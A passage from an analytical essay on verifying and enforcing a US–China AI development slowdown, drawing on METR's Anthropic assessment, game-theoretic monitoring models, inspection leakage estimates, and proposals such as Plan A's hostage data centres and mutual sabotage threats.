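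The estimates are still too imprecise to enforce an exact limit. If an agreement had capped progress at 1.5 times its earlier pace, Anthropic would appear from the index to have broken it, but Anthropic could reply that METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3. The parties would need a wide margin, a better measure, or a rule about inputs that inspectors could check against records.

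METR's access also revealed a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report. In August, the public version said that AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called exceeding two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

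Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep out information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Readers cannot check the redacted evidence, but METR could disclose that it had relied on it and describe in general terms what was missing, so they know where they are taking METR's word.

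Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capability and safety research, and METR had not reached any conclusion on this. The AI Futures Project's minimum shares of compute depend on that division. Nobody has yet shown that an outsider can audit the division at a leading company, even one that invited the auditor in.

A similar exercise would suit two American companies. If METR applied the same method at OpenAI and Anthropic, each could learn how fast the other was progressing without reading its code, but both would have to trust METR's judgment and independence. One member of METR's Anthropic team had declined a job offer from the company, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

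An evaluator that holds secrets from several laboratories is also an attractive target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its keys to public AI models in March, and that in May they searched its systems for weaknesses and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but considered both incidents near-misses.

### Enough access to prove compliance, or enough to do harm

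The United States and China have no equivalent of METR, an outsider that both would trust with their secrets. If they inspect each other directly, every inspector works for a rival. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, describes the resulting problem. Inspectors must see enough to be sure that a state is complying, but what they see may also help their own government defeat or outcompete it. An agreement is possible only if inspectors can prove compliance with less access than would endanger the inspected side. Otherwise, both sides may prefer a treaty to an arms race and still not sign one.

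Coe and Vaynman found this problem in Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, in the rivalry of the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War. They estimate that these cases account for almost 40% of all global arming over two centuries. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to listen to the communications of Saddam Hussein's security services. Iraq therefore had reason to suspect inspectors of spying, whether or not it was also hiding weapons.

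AI research is much harder to inspect than battleships were. The Washington Naval Treaty needed no inspectors because battleships were visible from outside, but the logs a laboratory would use to prove it is following the rules may also contain its best methods.

The leading developer has more secrets to lose. A rival that saw its records would learn which methods work and which failed, and this could save the rival a lot of compute. This form of diffusion would shorten the time the rival needs to catch up. During a pause, the trailing developer could not use the methods without cheating, but it would still know them if the agreement collapsed.

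Gan's payoff values give a rough idea of how much leakage a leader could accept. Suppose that it would get 60% of control in a race without an agreement, and that inspections leak so much that control becomes equal:

- Racing without signing is worth 1.24 to the leader.
- A pause that holds is worth 2.5, even after the leak.
- If the pause collapses into an open race, the leader gets 1.0, because its advantage has gone.

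The leader then does better by signing if the pause has more than a 16% chance of holding. That threshold rises to 34% if every failure is a successful secret advance by the rival, which leaves the leader with 0.6. A leader that accepted these values would tolerate quite intrusive inspections. But the values assume a 40% chance of catastrophe in a race, and a leader that thought racing was safer would guard its secrets more closely.

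The trailing developer has fewer methods worth stealing, but inspections could expose how weak it is. A Chinese laboratory's records might show that it had fewer chips than the United States feared, or that it relied heavily on distilling American models. They might also identify the smugglers who supplied its Nvidia chips, whom the United States could then shut down. Once the United States knew the size of its lead, it might ask for better terms or decide that it could win without a deal.

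The Soviet Union was in this position in the 1950s. In 1955 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the two countries let each other's aircraft photograph their military sites. Nikita Khrushchev rejected the plan as espionage. The photographs would have revealed how far behind the Soviet Union was in long-range bombers and, a few years later, missiles. Secrecy hid that weakness for a while, but it also encouraged the American missile build-up. A trailing developer might therefore gain more from openness than it expects, though its leaders would have to accept a weaker bargaining position.

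### What the nuclear treaties let inspectors see

By the late 1980s the Soviet Union had changed its mind, and the two sides found ways to limit what inspectors learned. AI Frontiers describes American and Russian inspectors walking into each other's bases and counting warheads by hand, and argues that inspectors could check work logs in a similar way. The warhead inspections were much more restricted than this description suggests.

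Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, up to 30 American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Votkinsk had produced the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and still made the SS-25, which it allowed. The first stages of the two missiles looked alike from outside. The Americans could not enter the factory, so they watched its exits, measured vehicles big enough to carry a banned missile, and X-rayed part of their contents. They could also have a few missile canisters opened each year.

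New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the number of warheads on long-range missiles. Each country could make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. At a missile base, the inspectors chose a missile, and their hosts opened its nose after covering the warheads. The inspectors counted the covered objects and could use a radiation detector to test any object that the hosts claimed was not nuclear.

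These procedures worked because inspectors could count warheads without learning how they were designed. Some checks on AI are similar. An inspector can count chips without switching them on, and a network tap at the edge of a data centre can monitor what goes in and out, much as inspectors did at the factory gate. Replaying computations, or using proofs that hide the data, extends this approach to the work the chips do. But it fails for rules about research methods, because the inspector would have to examine the very code the company wants to keep secret.

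Agreed procedures could still reduce the damage from exposing company secrets. Inspectors might read records only in a guarded room, see a random sample instead of everything, and take out only a verdict. The agreement could also use rules that inspectors can check with less sensitive information. For example, they could confirm that a company had waited 60 days before letting a new model do research, without learning how the model was trained. This would favour simple limits over the detailed post-training rules that whole-lab inspection makes possible.

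### Three levels of openness

The AI Futures Project describes three options for how much to reveal under Plan A, its proposal for a long US–Chinese slowdown. With total research transparency, companies publish their training code and algorithms but protect model weights and some data. With filtered transparency, selected auditors and researchers stay in an isolated facility for a long time, where they see the secrets and send out reports that both sides have agreed to release. With algorithmic security, the auditors and researchers also work in isolation but can send out almost nothing, perhaps only an occasional yes or no.

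One person estimated both how much each option would leak to covert projects and how much safety information it would give governments and the public. These estimates are judgments, and nobody has tried any of the options.

| Option | Share of total progress leaked in usable form | Share of safety information available, weighted by importance |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 38% | 90% |
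| Filtered transparency | 24% | 40% |
| Algorithmic security | 7% | 0% |

Under total transparency, 67% of the progress from algorithms and data would leak. So would 10% of the progress from training compute, which a thief can obtain by stealing the finished weights. If the two categories are weighted equally, about 38% of progress would leak overall. Even the strictest option would leak 14% of the progress from algorithms and data.

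Moving from algorithmic security to filtered transparency adds 17 percentage points of leakage and 40 points of safety information. Moving from there to total transparency adds another 14 points of leakage and 50 of information. By these estimates, a government that had already accepted filtered transparency would have good reason to go further. The author prefers total transparency partly because each country's regulators could see the other's rules and the research behind them, so no single body would have to decide for everyone from secret evidence.

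The leader would bear most of that loss. The estimates cover only what reaches covert projects, but published research would also reach the trailing developer's ordinary laboratories. Companies would have less reason to pay for safety research that rivals could copy, so the author suggests large subsidies.

Algorithmic security could still be useful for a slowdown, despite the 0% in the last row. That figure measures the information available for decisions about safety, but a yes or no is enough to report whether the other side is complying, if both sides trust the people in the isolated facility. A yes or no could support a fixed rule, such as a halt to training. It would be a poor basis for an agreement that lets development continue as long as it is safe, because governments would need the evidence to decide what to allow next.

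## How much monitoring deters cheating, and how that changes over time

Inspectors will miss some violations, so the parties need to know how many can go undetected before cheating becomes worthwhile. Gan calculates this using the payoffs from his main example. A country gets 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it advances while its rival pauses, 1.0 if both advance, and 0.6 if it pauses while its rival advances.

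In his game, both countries pay for monitoring in advance and then choose whether to comply. If one secretly advances, inspectors find proof at a random time, at an average rate of m a month. The other country has a response window of w months in which to act on the proof. If the proof arrives within that window, that country restarts its own programme and both race. Otherwise the secret advance succeeds.

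### The least monitoring that deters

The condition for a stable agreement follows in four steps:

1. Inspectors catch a cheat within the window with probability 1 − e^(−mw). More monitoring or a longer window raises that chance.
2. The cheat gets 1.0 if inspectors catch it in time and 3.2 if they don't, while complying is worth 2.5. Complying is at least as good if e^(−mw) × (3.2 − 1.0) is no more than 2.5 − 1.0.
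3. Solving for m gives m ≥ x/w, where x = ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383. The number x measures temptation. It rises with the reward for a successful secret advance and falls as complying becomes more valuable.
4. Each country pays 27m for monitoring, in the same units as the payoffs. It gains 1.5 from a pause compared with a race, so it will pay for at most 1.5/27 = 0.0556 findings a month.

With a 12-month window, deterrence needs 0.383/12 = 0.0319 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average. The countries would pay for this much monitoring, though it would use up more than half of what they gain from the pause. With a 6.89-month window, the least monitoring that deters cheating equals the most they will pay for. With a shorter window, deterring cheating costs more than the agreement is worth. The 6.89 months depends on the figure of 27, which Gan chose for illustration.

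At 0.0319 findings a month, inspectors catch only 32% of secret advances in time. Cheating still offers no expected benefit, because the 68% chance of succeeding and gaining 0.7 more than by complying is roughly offset by the 32% chance of being caught and losing 1.5.

This would do little to help a government whose rival misjudged the odds and cheated anyway. To hold the chance of a successful secret advance to 10%, the countries would need monitoring that produces 0.192 findings a month, which would cost more than three times what they would accept. If they spent their whole gain on monitoring, inspectors would still catch only 49% of secret advances within 12 months.

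Replaying a small sample of the work done on declared chips could easily detect large violations at the required rate. Reaching that rate is harder for hidden sites. Koopmanschap and Barten note that it is hard to estimate from public information what intelligence agencies could detect, so outsiders can't tell whether a 32% chance of discovery within a year is realistic.

However, monitors would probably have more time to find a hidden project than Gan's window allows, because that window assumes the cheating developer runs its whole normal research programme in secret. With only 0.5% of its chips, the trailing developer's own research would run at about 7% of its usual speed. In the earlier 100-point example, it would then need about 30 months to catch up instead of 12, and deterring it would require 0.013 findings a month. These figures assume that such a small project could still learn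 from the leader's methods at the normal rate, which is doubtful.

### Why the window shrinks during a pause

If the trailing developer cheats, the leader's response window is the time the trailing developer needs to catch up minus the time the leader needs to restart. If restarting is immediate, the window is 12 months at the start of the pause. While both sides comply, their models and the gap between them stay the same, but both keep adding chips. In Gan's model, compute doubles every six months, so research capacity doubles every year. A trailing developer that starts cheating a year into the pause has the same model it had on the first day, but its own research runs twice as fast. The window shrinks by less than half because extra chips don't speed up diffusion.

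| Month when the secret advance begins | Response window (months) | Findings a month needed to deter it | Value of complying, after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

Racing without an agreement is worth 1.0 to each country. The agreement stops being worthwhile at month 18.9, when the window falls to 6.89 months, though the capability gap does not change up to that point. By month 24 the countries could still deter cheating, but complying would be worth only 0.70 to each, so they would rather race.

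A fixed standard for detection can therefore fail partway through the agreement. Inspectors who took ten months to find a secret advance would be quick enough at the start, but if the advance began in month 12, the trailing developer would catch up before the inspectors found it.

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal, has the same weakness on a larger scale. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* calculates that compute would grow about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, while the deal held back software. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion (very rapid self-improvement by AI) about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would then take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. If the response window were two weeks, Gan's condition would require about 0.8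 findings a month, about 15 times what the countries in his example would pay for.

*Additional research for plan a*, written by one of the plan's authors, explains that the AI Futures Project let compute grow in Plan A because algorithms, unlike chips, leak to covert projects. It also suggests studying a version that limits compute instead.

A trailing developer that cheats may overtake the leader and still finish second. Gan simulated a trailing developer that cheats from the first day while the leader observes a full 36-month pause. The trailing developer overtakes, but the leader restarts on schedule and reaches the final milestone first, in month 39.6. Once the trailing developer is ahead, it has nobody to learn from, and its own research runs at only 13% of the leader's speed. The shrinking window therefore matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because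 a country could use its better models against its rival before either finished.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) judges an agreement's stability by how much the first country to defect raises its chance of winning the race. By that measure, the trailing developer in this simulation would gain nothing by defecting first, and the leader would be the one to monitor. Gan fixes the trailing developer's window for responding to the leader at 12 months, but growing compute would also shrink that window. If the leader had to finish the race to win, and a temporary lead for the trailing developer did no harm, his formula would end the agreement at month 22.8. If 12 months of full-speed progress were enough for the leader to win, the agreement would end at month 12.4.

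### What moves the end date

The table changes one input at a time and keeps the rest of the main example.

| Change | Last month in which the agreement is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
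| Both sides do the leader's amount of safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader would get 55% of control in a race | 10.8 |
| The leader would get 60% | 2.9 |
| The trailing developer would get 55% | 25.7 |

Of these changes, halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement the most. The model stops applying at month 31.8, because the rest of the 36-month pause is then too short for a developer that cheats to catch up before the scheduled restart. Raising the cost of monitoring by about 74% is enough to prevent an agreement from starting. Delays in restarting are also a serious disadvantage, because each month of preparation adds a month to the time needed to catch up.

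Matched safety research works by making the pause more valuable. In Gan's simulation, it lowers the chance of catastrophe with a 36-month mutual pause from 2.3% to 1.6%, a cut of 32%. He applies the same cut to the payoff example, which lowers the risk there from 10% to 6.8% and raises the value of complying from 2.5 to 2.6. That makes cheating less tempting and each side willing to pay more for monitoring. The shortest workable window falls from 6.89 months to 5.44.

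The benefit disappears if checking the safety research adds more than 27% to the cost of monitoring. Nobody knows what those checks would cost, and Anthropic dropped a similar check before METR could finish it.

The last three rows change each side's stake. If the leader would take 60% of control in a race and keeps the same share in a pause, the trailing developer gets 2.14 from complying and 3.2 from a successful secret advance. Compared with the main example, it has more to gain from cheating and less to gain from the agreement, so the window has to be at least 11.15 months. If the leader instead conceded equal control in the pause, while still expecting 60% in a race, the agreement would last until about month 17 under Gan's formulas, rather than month 2.9.

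### Rivals that are closer together

A trailing developer with more compute depends less on diffusion and catches up sooner. In every row below, the trailing developer is six months behind. It was keeping pace before the pause in all but the last row, where its greater compute would already have been closing the gap.

| Compute for its own research, as a share of the leader's | Share of its initial progress from diffusion | Window at the start (months) | Last worthwhile month |
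|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (main example) | 81% | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| About 7% | 61% | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| About 18% | 41% | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| 50% | None | 6.0 | It cannot start |
| 100% | None | 4.4 | It cannot start |

The second row may describe the United States and China better than the first, since Anthropic's estimate would give China about 9% of American compute. If Chinese developers used their compute as effectively as American developers do, the agreement would last somewhat less than eight months at Gan's monitoring cost.

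Two American companies could be near the bottom of the table. Deterring a rival that has as much compute as the leader takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. If neither company learned from the other, a trailing company with equal compute would have to be at least 11.6 months behind for an agreement to start. The minimum would be 7.3 months if it had half the leader's compute and 4.9 months if it had a quarter.

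Companies in the same country might pay less for monitoring, since they can share auditors and a regulator. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement between companies with equal compute could start despite a gap of only six months, but by Gan's formula it would last about five months. A regulator could make it last longer by fining a company that cheats or suspending its permission to train, so that the company would lose more than the pause.

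If the two rivals are also equal in capability, a secret advance puts the cheat ahead immediately, so the response window, as Gan first defines it, is zero. He therefore asks how large a lead a cheat would need for a decisive advantage. If six months of full-speed progress were enough, no agreement could start. If the cheat needed nine months, the agreement would last until month 5.7, and if it needed 12, until month 12.4. Nobody knows how large a decisive lead in AI would be, so equal rivals would probably disagree about how quickly inspectors had to work.

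### Whether the complying side would restart

Monitoring deters cheating only if a potential cheat expects the complying country to restart development after inspectors report a secret advance. Restarting is rational if the control the country expects to recover is worth more than the extra cost and danger of a race. In the main example, the country recovers half of the control. That half is worth 2, and the country has a 60% chance of surviving to use it, so the expected gain is 1.2. Restarting also adds 0.6 in development costs and a 20-percentage-point higher chance of losing the 1 it gets from survival, for a total expected loss of 0.8. The gain is larger, so the country restarts.

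With the other inputs unchanged, the leader's threat to race stops being credible once the chance of catastrophe in a race exceeds 53%. In Gan's simulation of the AI Futures Project scenario that supplies many of his inputs, a race from the start of the pause has an 80% chance of catastrophe. The leader would rather let the trailing developer win than join such a race, so no amount of monitoring would deter cheating.

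Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. But a safer race leaves each side with less to gain from avoiding it, and the response window keeps shrinking. At those risk levels, the agreement works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. For the first six months, it would have to depend on trust or some other penalty.

A lower risk of catastrophe doesn't solve the problem. If full-speed development by the leader alone carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, a race between the two countries carries a 28% chance. The threat to restart is then credible from the first day, but avoiding the race brings so little benefit that the agreement fails almost immediately, at month 0.1. Halving the monitoring cost extends the agreement to month 5.3. This kind of deterrence therefore works only if both governments consider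 a race dangerous enough to avoid but safe enough to join if the other side cheats.

Plan A relies on a harsher threat, in which each side can destroy the other's data centres. Forethought doubts that a government would carry it out, because the cheat could retaliate against the enforcer's own data centres and the economic damage would be immediate and enormous. The cheat might also have already copied its models elsewhere, in which case the attack would not restore the balance. The fear of retaliation that deters a nuclear attack would here deter a country from enforcing the deal. Restarting research is a more believable threat, because it would do the country much less harm and let it compete.

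### When the danger itself deters

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), economists at MIT and Columbia, reached a different conclusion about high risk in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. They modelled two profit-seeking firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Disaster becomes possible when the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research. Each firm sees its rival's progress only after a fixed delay, when the rival releases a model.

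Suppose, with invented numbers, that a year of full-speed progress raises a firm's profits by 20% and lowers its rival's by 10%, and that safety research advances at half that speed. If both firms race, their profits grow by about 10% a year, while if both keep pace with safety research, they grow by about 5%. Assume also that the yearly risk of disaster is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety. The model then gives three cases:

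| Yearly risk of disaster | Can the firms sustain a mutual slowdown? |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | No, however quickly each sees the other's progress |
| From 5% to 10% | Only if the delay is short enough |
| 10% or more | Yes, whatever the delay |

The middle case resembles Gan's. A firm that speeds up in secret builds a lead before its rival responds and keeps it afterward, so a longer delay makes cheating more attractive. Fudenberg and Koh point out that embedded evaluators such as METR would shorten the delay by reporting on models before release.

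When risk is high in the two-firm model, each firm slows down without any threat from the other, whereas in Gan's model high risk makes the threat less credible. The results differ because the models make different assumptions about how dangerous it is for one firm to cheat alone. In the two-firm model, the danger depends on the most capable firm, so a firm racing alone faces as much danger as two racing together. In Gan's example, advancing alone is only half as dangerous as a race.

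His results are very sensitive to that assumption. If a lone advance carried a 15% risk instead of 20%, his formula would require a window of 8.8 months, and the agreement would end around month 11. At 30% the window would have to be only 2.25 months, and at 34% the temptation would disappear. If the main danger is losing control of the most advanced model, whoever builds it, the two-firm assumption is more realistic and the agreement needs less monitoring. But governments would have to believe this about their own programmes, and one confident in its safety work might not.

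### False alarms, secrets and mistrust

Gan and *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) both assume that every finding of cheating is true. The latter analyses a repeated game in which an alarm can sound only if somebody has cheated, and notes that nobody has measured the chance of detection. Real inspections would produce false alarms. If inspectors made one false finding every five years on average, and each one ended the pause, an agreement that both sides kept would have a 26% chance of collapsing within 18 months. The parties could investigate before responding, but each month of investigation would shorten the window as much as a month's delay in restarting.

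The game also counts only the resources spent on monitoring, not the loss if inspections expose secrets. If that loss reached about three-quarters of the resources a country spends on monitoring, the agreement in the main example could not start. A leader with valuable methods might reach that point well before its rival.

Gan also assumes that detecting cheating on the last day of the window is as useful as detecting it on the first, since either returns the countries to the same race with the same odds. In practice, a leader that learned of the cheating late would have lost most of its lead. On the other hand, he considers only one round of decisions. Countries that expected to renew the agreement many times would have more to lose by cheating, so the agreement could last longer.

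Even if every condition holds, the countries may still race. At the lowest level of monitoring that deters cheating, a country that expects its rival to cheat gets a payoff of 1.0 by cheating too and about 0.73 by complying. Monitoring makes mutual compliance stable once both sides expect it, but it doesn't create that expectation. A race also remains possible in Fudenberg and Koh's two-firm model, however short the delay.

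An earlier model, Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), examines how the race depends on how quickly a firm learns that its rival has stopped. If firms learn this too slowly, both may race until disaster, even at risk levels where they would stop if they could see each other. Learning it somewhat faster can make things worse. If the firms only partly trust each other, each may prefer to wait for proof that the other has stopped, and quicker proof makes waiting more attractive. Stopping first becomes worthwhile again only when the rival would learn of it and follow almost immediately. Two developers could avoid some of this waiting by stopping on the same date, with inspectors already in place.

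## How each side protects itself if the other defects

Even good inspectors may discover a secret advance late, and a rival may also leave the agreement openly. Before signing, each developer will want to know what it could still do if the other defects. The leader mainly needs to restart before its rival catches up. The trailing developer has to worry that the leader would restart with a better model and more chips.

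### Keeping research ready to restart

If a rival secretly defects, inspectors must find the advance and the leader must restart before the rival catches up. Suppose detection takes seven months and restarting takes two, for a total of nine. In Gan's model, the leader is safe at the start of the pause, but not a year later, when its rival needs only 8.6 months to catch up.

A slow restart shortens the agreement less if monitoring costs less. At Gan's main monitoring cost, a one-month restart delay shortens the agreement by about four months. At half that cost, the same delay makes the agreement end at month 30.6 instead of month 31.8, but a second month of delay shortens it by another five months.

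To restart quickly, a developer needs researchers who are still in practice, a plan for the next training run, saved copies of its models, and chips that can return to research. Safety research helps because it uses many of the same skills and machines. Some inspection measures make restarting slower. If inspectors have removed the fast cables between racks, an honest developer must reinstall them before it can train a large model, while a covert project already has its cables in place.

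Preparing to respond to a breach also looks like preparing to commit one. A government that sees its rival keep an experienced team, a detailed training plan and idle chips can't easily tell which the rival intends. The government may then build up its own reserve, which alarms the rival. Political scientists call this a security dilemma.

The parties could reduce the suspicion by declaring their reserves. Each could keep an agreed number of fully cabled racks switched off behind the other side's seals and cameras, so that the other side would know immediately if they were used. Teams could rehearse by retraining an old model, which tests the people and machines without producing new capability. Plans for the next model are harder to handle, because designing it is itself capability research. A very fast restart also leaves less time to correct a false alarm before both sides are racing.

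### Giving the leader more time

The leader can also lengthen the catch-up time by protecting its models and algorithms, which reduces diffusion, or by restricting its rival's chips, which slows the rival's own research. Gan's formulas give a rule of thumb for small changes. Cutting the rival's own research by 10% adds about 10% of the raw lead to the catch-up time. Cutting diffusion by 10% adds about 10% of the difference between the catch-up time and the raw lead.

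With a raw lead of six months and a catch-up time of 12 months, the diffusion cut and the research cut each add about 0.6 months. If the rival has more compute and would catch up in 9.1 months, the research cut still adds 0.6 months, but the diffusion cut adds only 0.3. Security therefore matters most against a rival that depends on the leader's work, and chip restrictions matter more against a rival that can do its own research.

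Gan simulated larger changes in the full model. The last column shows the global chance of catastrophe if the leader alone pauses as long as it can without losing its lead. This assumes that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other.

| Change to the trailing developer | Catch-up time (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 29% |
| Research capacity grows half as fast | 13.3 | 24% |
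| Own research runs 25% slower | 13.5 | 24% |
| Diffusion halves | 14.9 | 18% |

The changes in the table differ in size, and Gan did not model what each would require, so the table does not show that security is the better policy. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, slowing the rival's research by 25% would mean taking away 44% of its research chips. Nobody knows what it would take to halve diffusion, which includes distillation, staff moving between companies, published papers and theft. If the leader halved diffusion before a mutual pause, its response window would start at 14.9 months, and deterring a secret advance would take about a fifth less monitoring.

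Theft of the leader's best model could undo these protections by closing the capability gap in a day. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe a scale of five security levels, of which only the highest can stop a well-resourced state's top-priority operations. They put AI companies at level two or three and doubt that quick fixes over a few months could raise them to four or five. A pause gives companies longer to improve their security, but it also gives thieves years to steal a best model that isn't changing. Chip restrictions would still help after a theft, because the thief would need compute to run and improve the model.

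Washington can impose export controls without Beijing's consent, but they may make Beijing less willing to sign an agreement. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that China would see a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage as containment. Withholding knowledge from foreign powers can also encourage them to invest more in their own research, as a reader who favoured research restrictions accepted in the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A.

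Better security is probably easier to combine with an agreement than tighter chip controls are. China would lose some of what it now learns from American models, but it would have little basis for objecting to a company protecting its own weights. Tightening chip controls during negotiations would look more like an attempt to win the race.

### What the trailing developer needs

The trailing developer's time to respond also shrinks as compute grows. Suppose the leader would need 12 months of full-speed progress to gain a decisive advantage. In Gan's model, the leader could make that progress secretly in 7.0 months if it started one year into the pause, and in 3.9 months if it started after two years. If the trailing developer secretly advanced at those times instead, the leader would have 8.6 and 5.7 months to respond, so the trailing developer would need faster inspections than the leader.

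Even a prompt response to a breach might not protect the trailing developer, because both sides would restart at once and the leader would still be ahead. The trailing developer therefore depends more on protections that work before a breach.

One protection is inspection on equal terms. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a plan in which American and Chinese auditors would work in each other's licensed data centres. Both countries would raise a shared ceiling on capability at the same time and rate. The essay, whose author contributed some of the plan's text, argues that China would accept because it is losing the race and would be better off with an enforced tie.

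*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay critical of Plan A, is less sure that China sees itself as losing. It points out that China leads in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and many other technologies, and may not believe that trailing by about eight months in AI would lead to its being dominated. One of Plan A's authors accepted that this would weaken China's reasons for a deal, but replied that if China were catching up, the United States would have more reason to want one.

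If inspectors miss the same percentage of chips on each side, the trailing developer is less protected because the leader has more chips. At a miss rate of 0.5% on each side, a leader with 900,000 chips has 4,500 hidden, and a trailing developer with 100,000 has 500. A limit on the number of missed chips would protect the trailing developer better than a limit on the percentage.

Close inspection can also spread a dangerous discovery to both governments. In the same discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader wanted China and the United States to station officials and researchers in each other's laboratories. Another replied that if anyone found an extremely efficient algorithm, both governments would learn it, and each could run it on a few hidden chips without the other noticing.

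The trailing developer will also want access to AI's benefits that the leader can't easily cut off. Under Plan A, models trained within the deal are available to everyone, but the leader could cut off access through its own data centres at any time. One of the plan's authors suggests storing large numbers of chips with a safer model permanently built in. A country that already held such chips could keep using the model if the deal broke down, and the chips couldn't be used to train another.

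Finally, the trailing developer could ask for a limit on how many chips the leader keeps ready for research. Suppose each side may keep only 50,000 chips ready, and its other chips need three months to return from other uses. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, a leader with 900,000 chips would restart at 24% of its full speed. The trailing developer could do research just as fast with its own 50,000 chips, so the leader could not pull away quickly. If each side could instead keep 10% of its chips ready, the leader would restart about three times as fast as its rival. The equal limit is safer for the trailing developer, but it weakens the leader's threat to restart.

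### Plan A's hostage data centres

Plan A goes much further by letting both countries build enormous amounts of compute during the slowdown. Chips are easier to guard than algorithms, and having more of them lets developers choose methods that are inefficient but easier to supervise, such as large models that reason in readable text instead of strings of internal numbers.

To keep either country from racing with those chips if the deal fails, Plan A puts new American-owned data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and new Chinese-owned ones in Canada, next to the United States. Each country's chips would work only while they received regular encrypted messages from the other country. Forethought explains that if China detected an American breach, it would stop sending the messages and destroy the American-owned data centres, and the United States could respond to a Chinese breach in the same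 way.

Putting the data centres abroad is meant to make it likely that they are destroyed if the deal fails, and to lower the risk of war. The United States could not easily defend a data centre in Mongolia, so its departing staff would wreck the machines to stop China from seizing them. If the data centres were in the United States, China would have to bomb American territory to destroy them, and might decide not to.

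Each country would also keep an agreed store of chips out of the other's reach, in proportion to its compute before the deal. Forethought compares the stores with the shares of world compute that Plan A projects for 2040:

| | Share of compute in 2040 | Share of the protected stores |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 35% | 80% |
| China | 20% | 8% |
| Rest of the world | 45% | 12% |

If both sides destroyed the new data centres, China's compute would fall from more than half of America's to a tenth. This protects the leader from losing its chip advantage through the deal. But China would have little reason to answer an American breach with destruction, because it would then race from a much worse position. If neither side destroyed anything, China would keep both its larger share of compute and the algorithms that the deal had made public. America would therefore want the new data centres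 destroyed if the deal collapsed, and China would want to keep them.

Forethought also doubts that destruction would come soon enough. A cheat could compromise the inspection equipment, perhaps with millions of AI systems looking for weaknesses. It might disable the chips' shutdown mechanism or fly in troops to defend the buildings. To keep the cheat from rebuilding, the other side would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, and by then those factories and robots might make up most of the physical economy.

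Forethought suggests that reliable AI systems could bomb the data centres automatically when they detect a breach, so that leaders have no chance to hesitate. That would make the threat more believable, but a single false alarm could wreck both economies before anyone reviewed it.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A describes how to destroy compute but gives no procedure for settling disputes. In Plan A's scenario, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that learns while it works. American regulators want a ban and Chinese regulators don't, so the two presidents bargain and threaten each other until they agree. A government would be reluctant to expose its economy to a rival on those terms. The rival might also use its power for unrelated reasons, for example if its own economy depended less on AI chips and would suffer less from mutual destruction. One of Plan A's writers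 replied that the group had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better procedure, but that even this loose arrangement is better than no deal.

Forethought leans towards a different order, in which governments first limit chips and let software improve slowly. If software progress then proved too hard to control safely, they could switch to adding chips. A country that had started by adding chips would have to destroy valuable data centres to make the opposite switch. The drawback is that better software leaks more easily and may be harder to supervise.

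### Threatening sabotage

A country could also threaten to sabotage its rival's AI projects without any special arrangement of data centres. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed this in 2025 and called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Their clearest trigger is an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems does AI research without people. The response would start with covert sabotage and could escalate to open cyberattacks and then physical strikes.

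The threat of sabotage could support a slowdown by making a secret advance less rewarding. In Gan's main example, a cheat whom inspectors catch in time still gets a payoff of 1.0 from the race that follows. If sabotage reduced that payoff to zero, the chance of catching a cheat needed to deter cheating would fall from 32% to 22%. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add that the threat gives reluctant states a reason to accept inspections. A state that raced anyway would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would slow it down.

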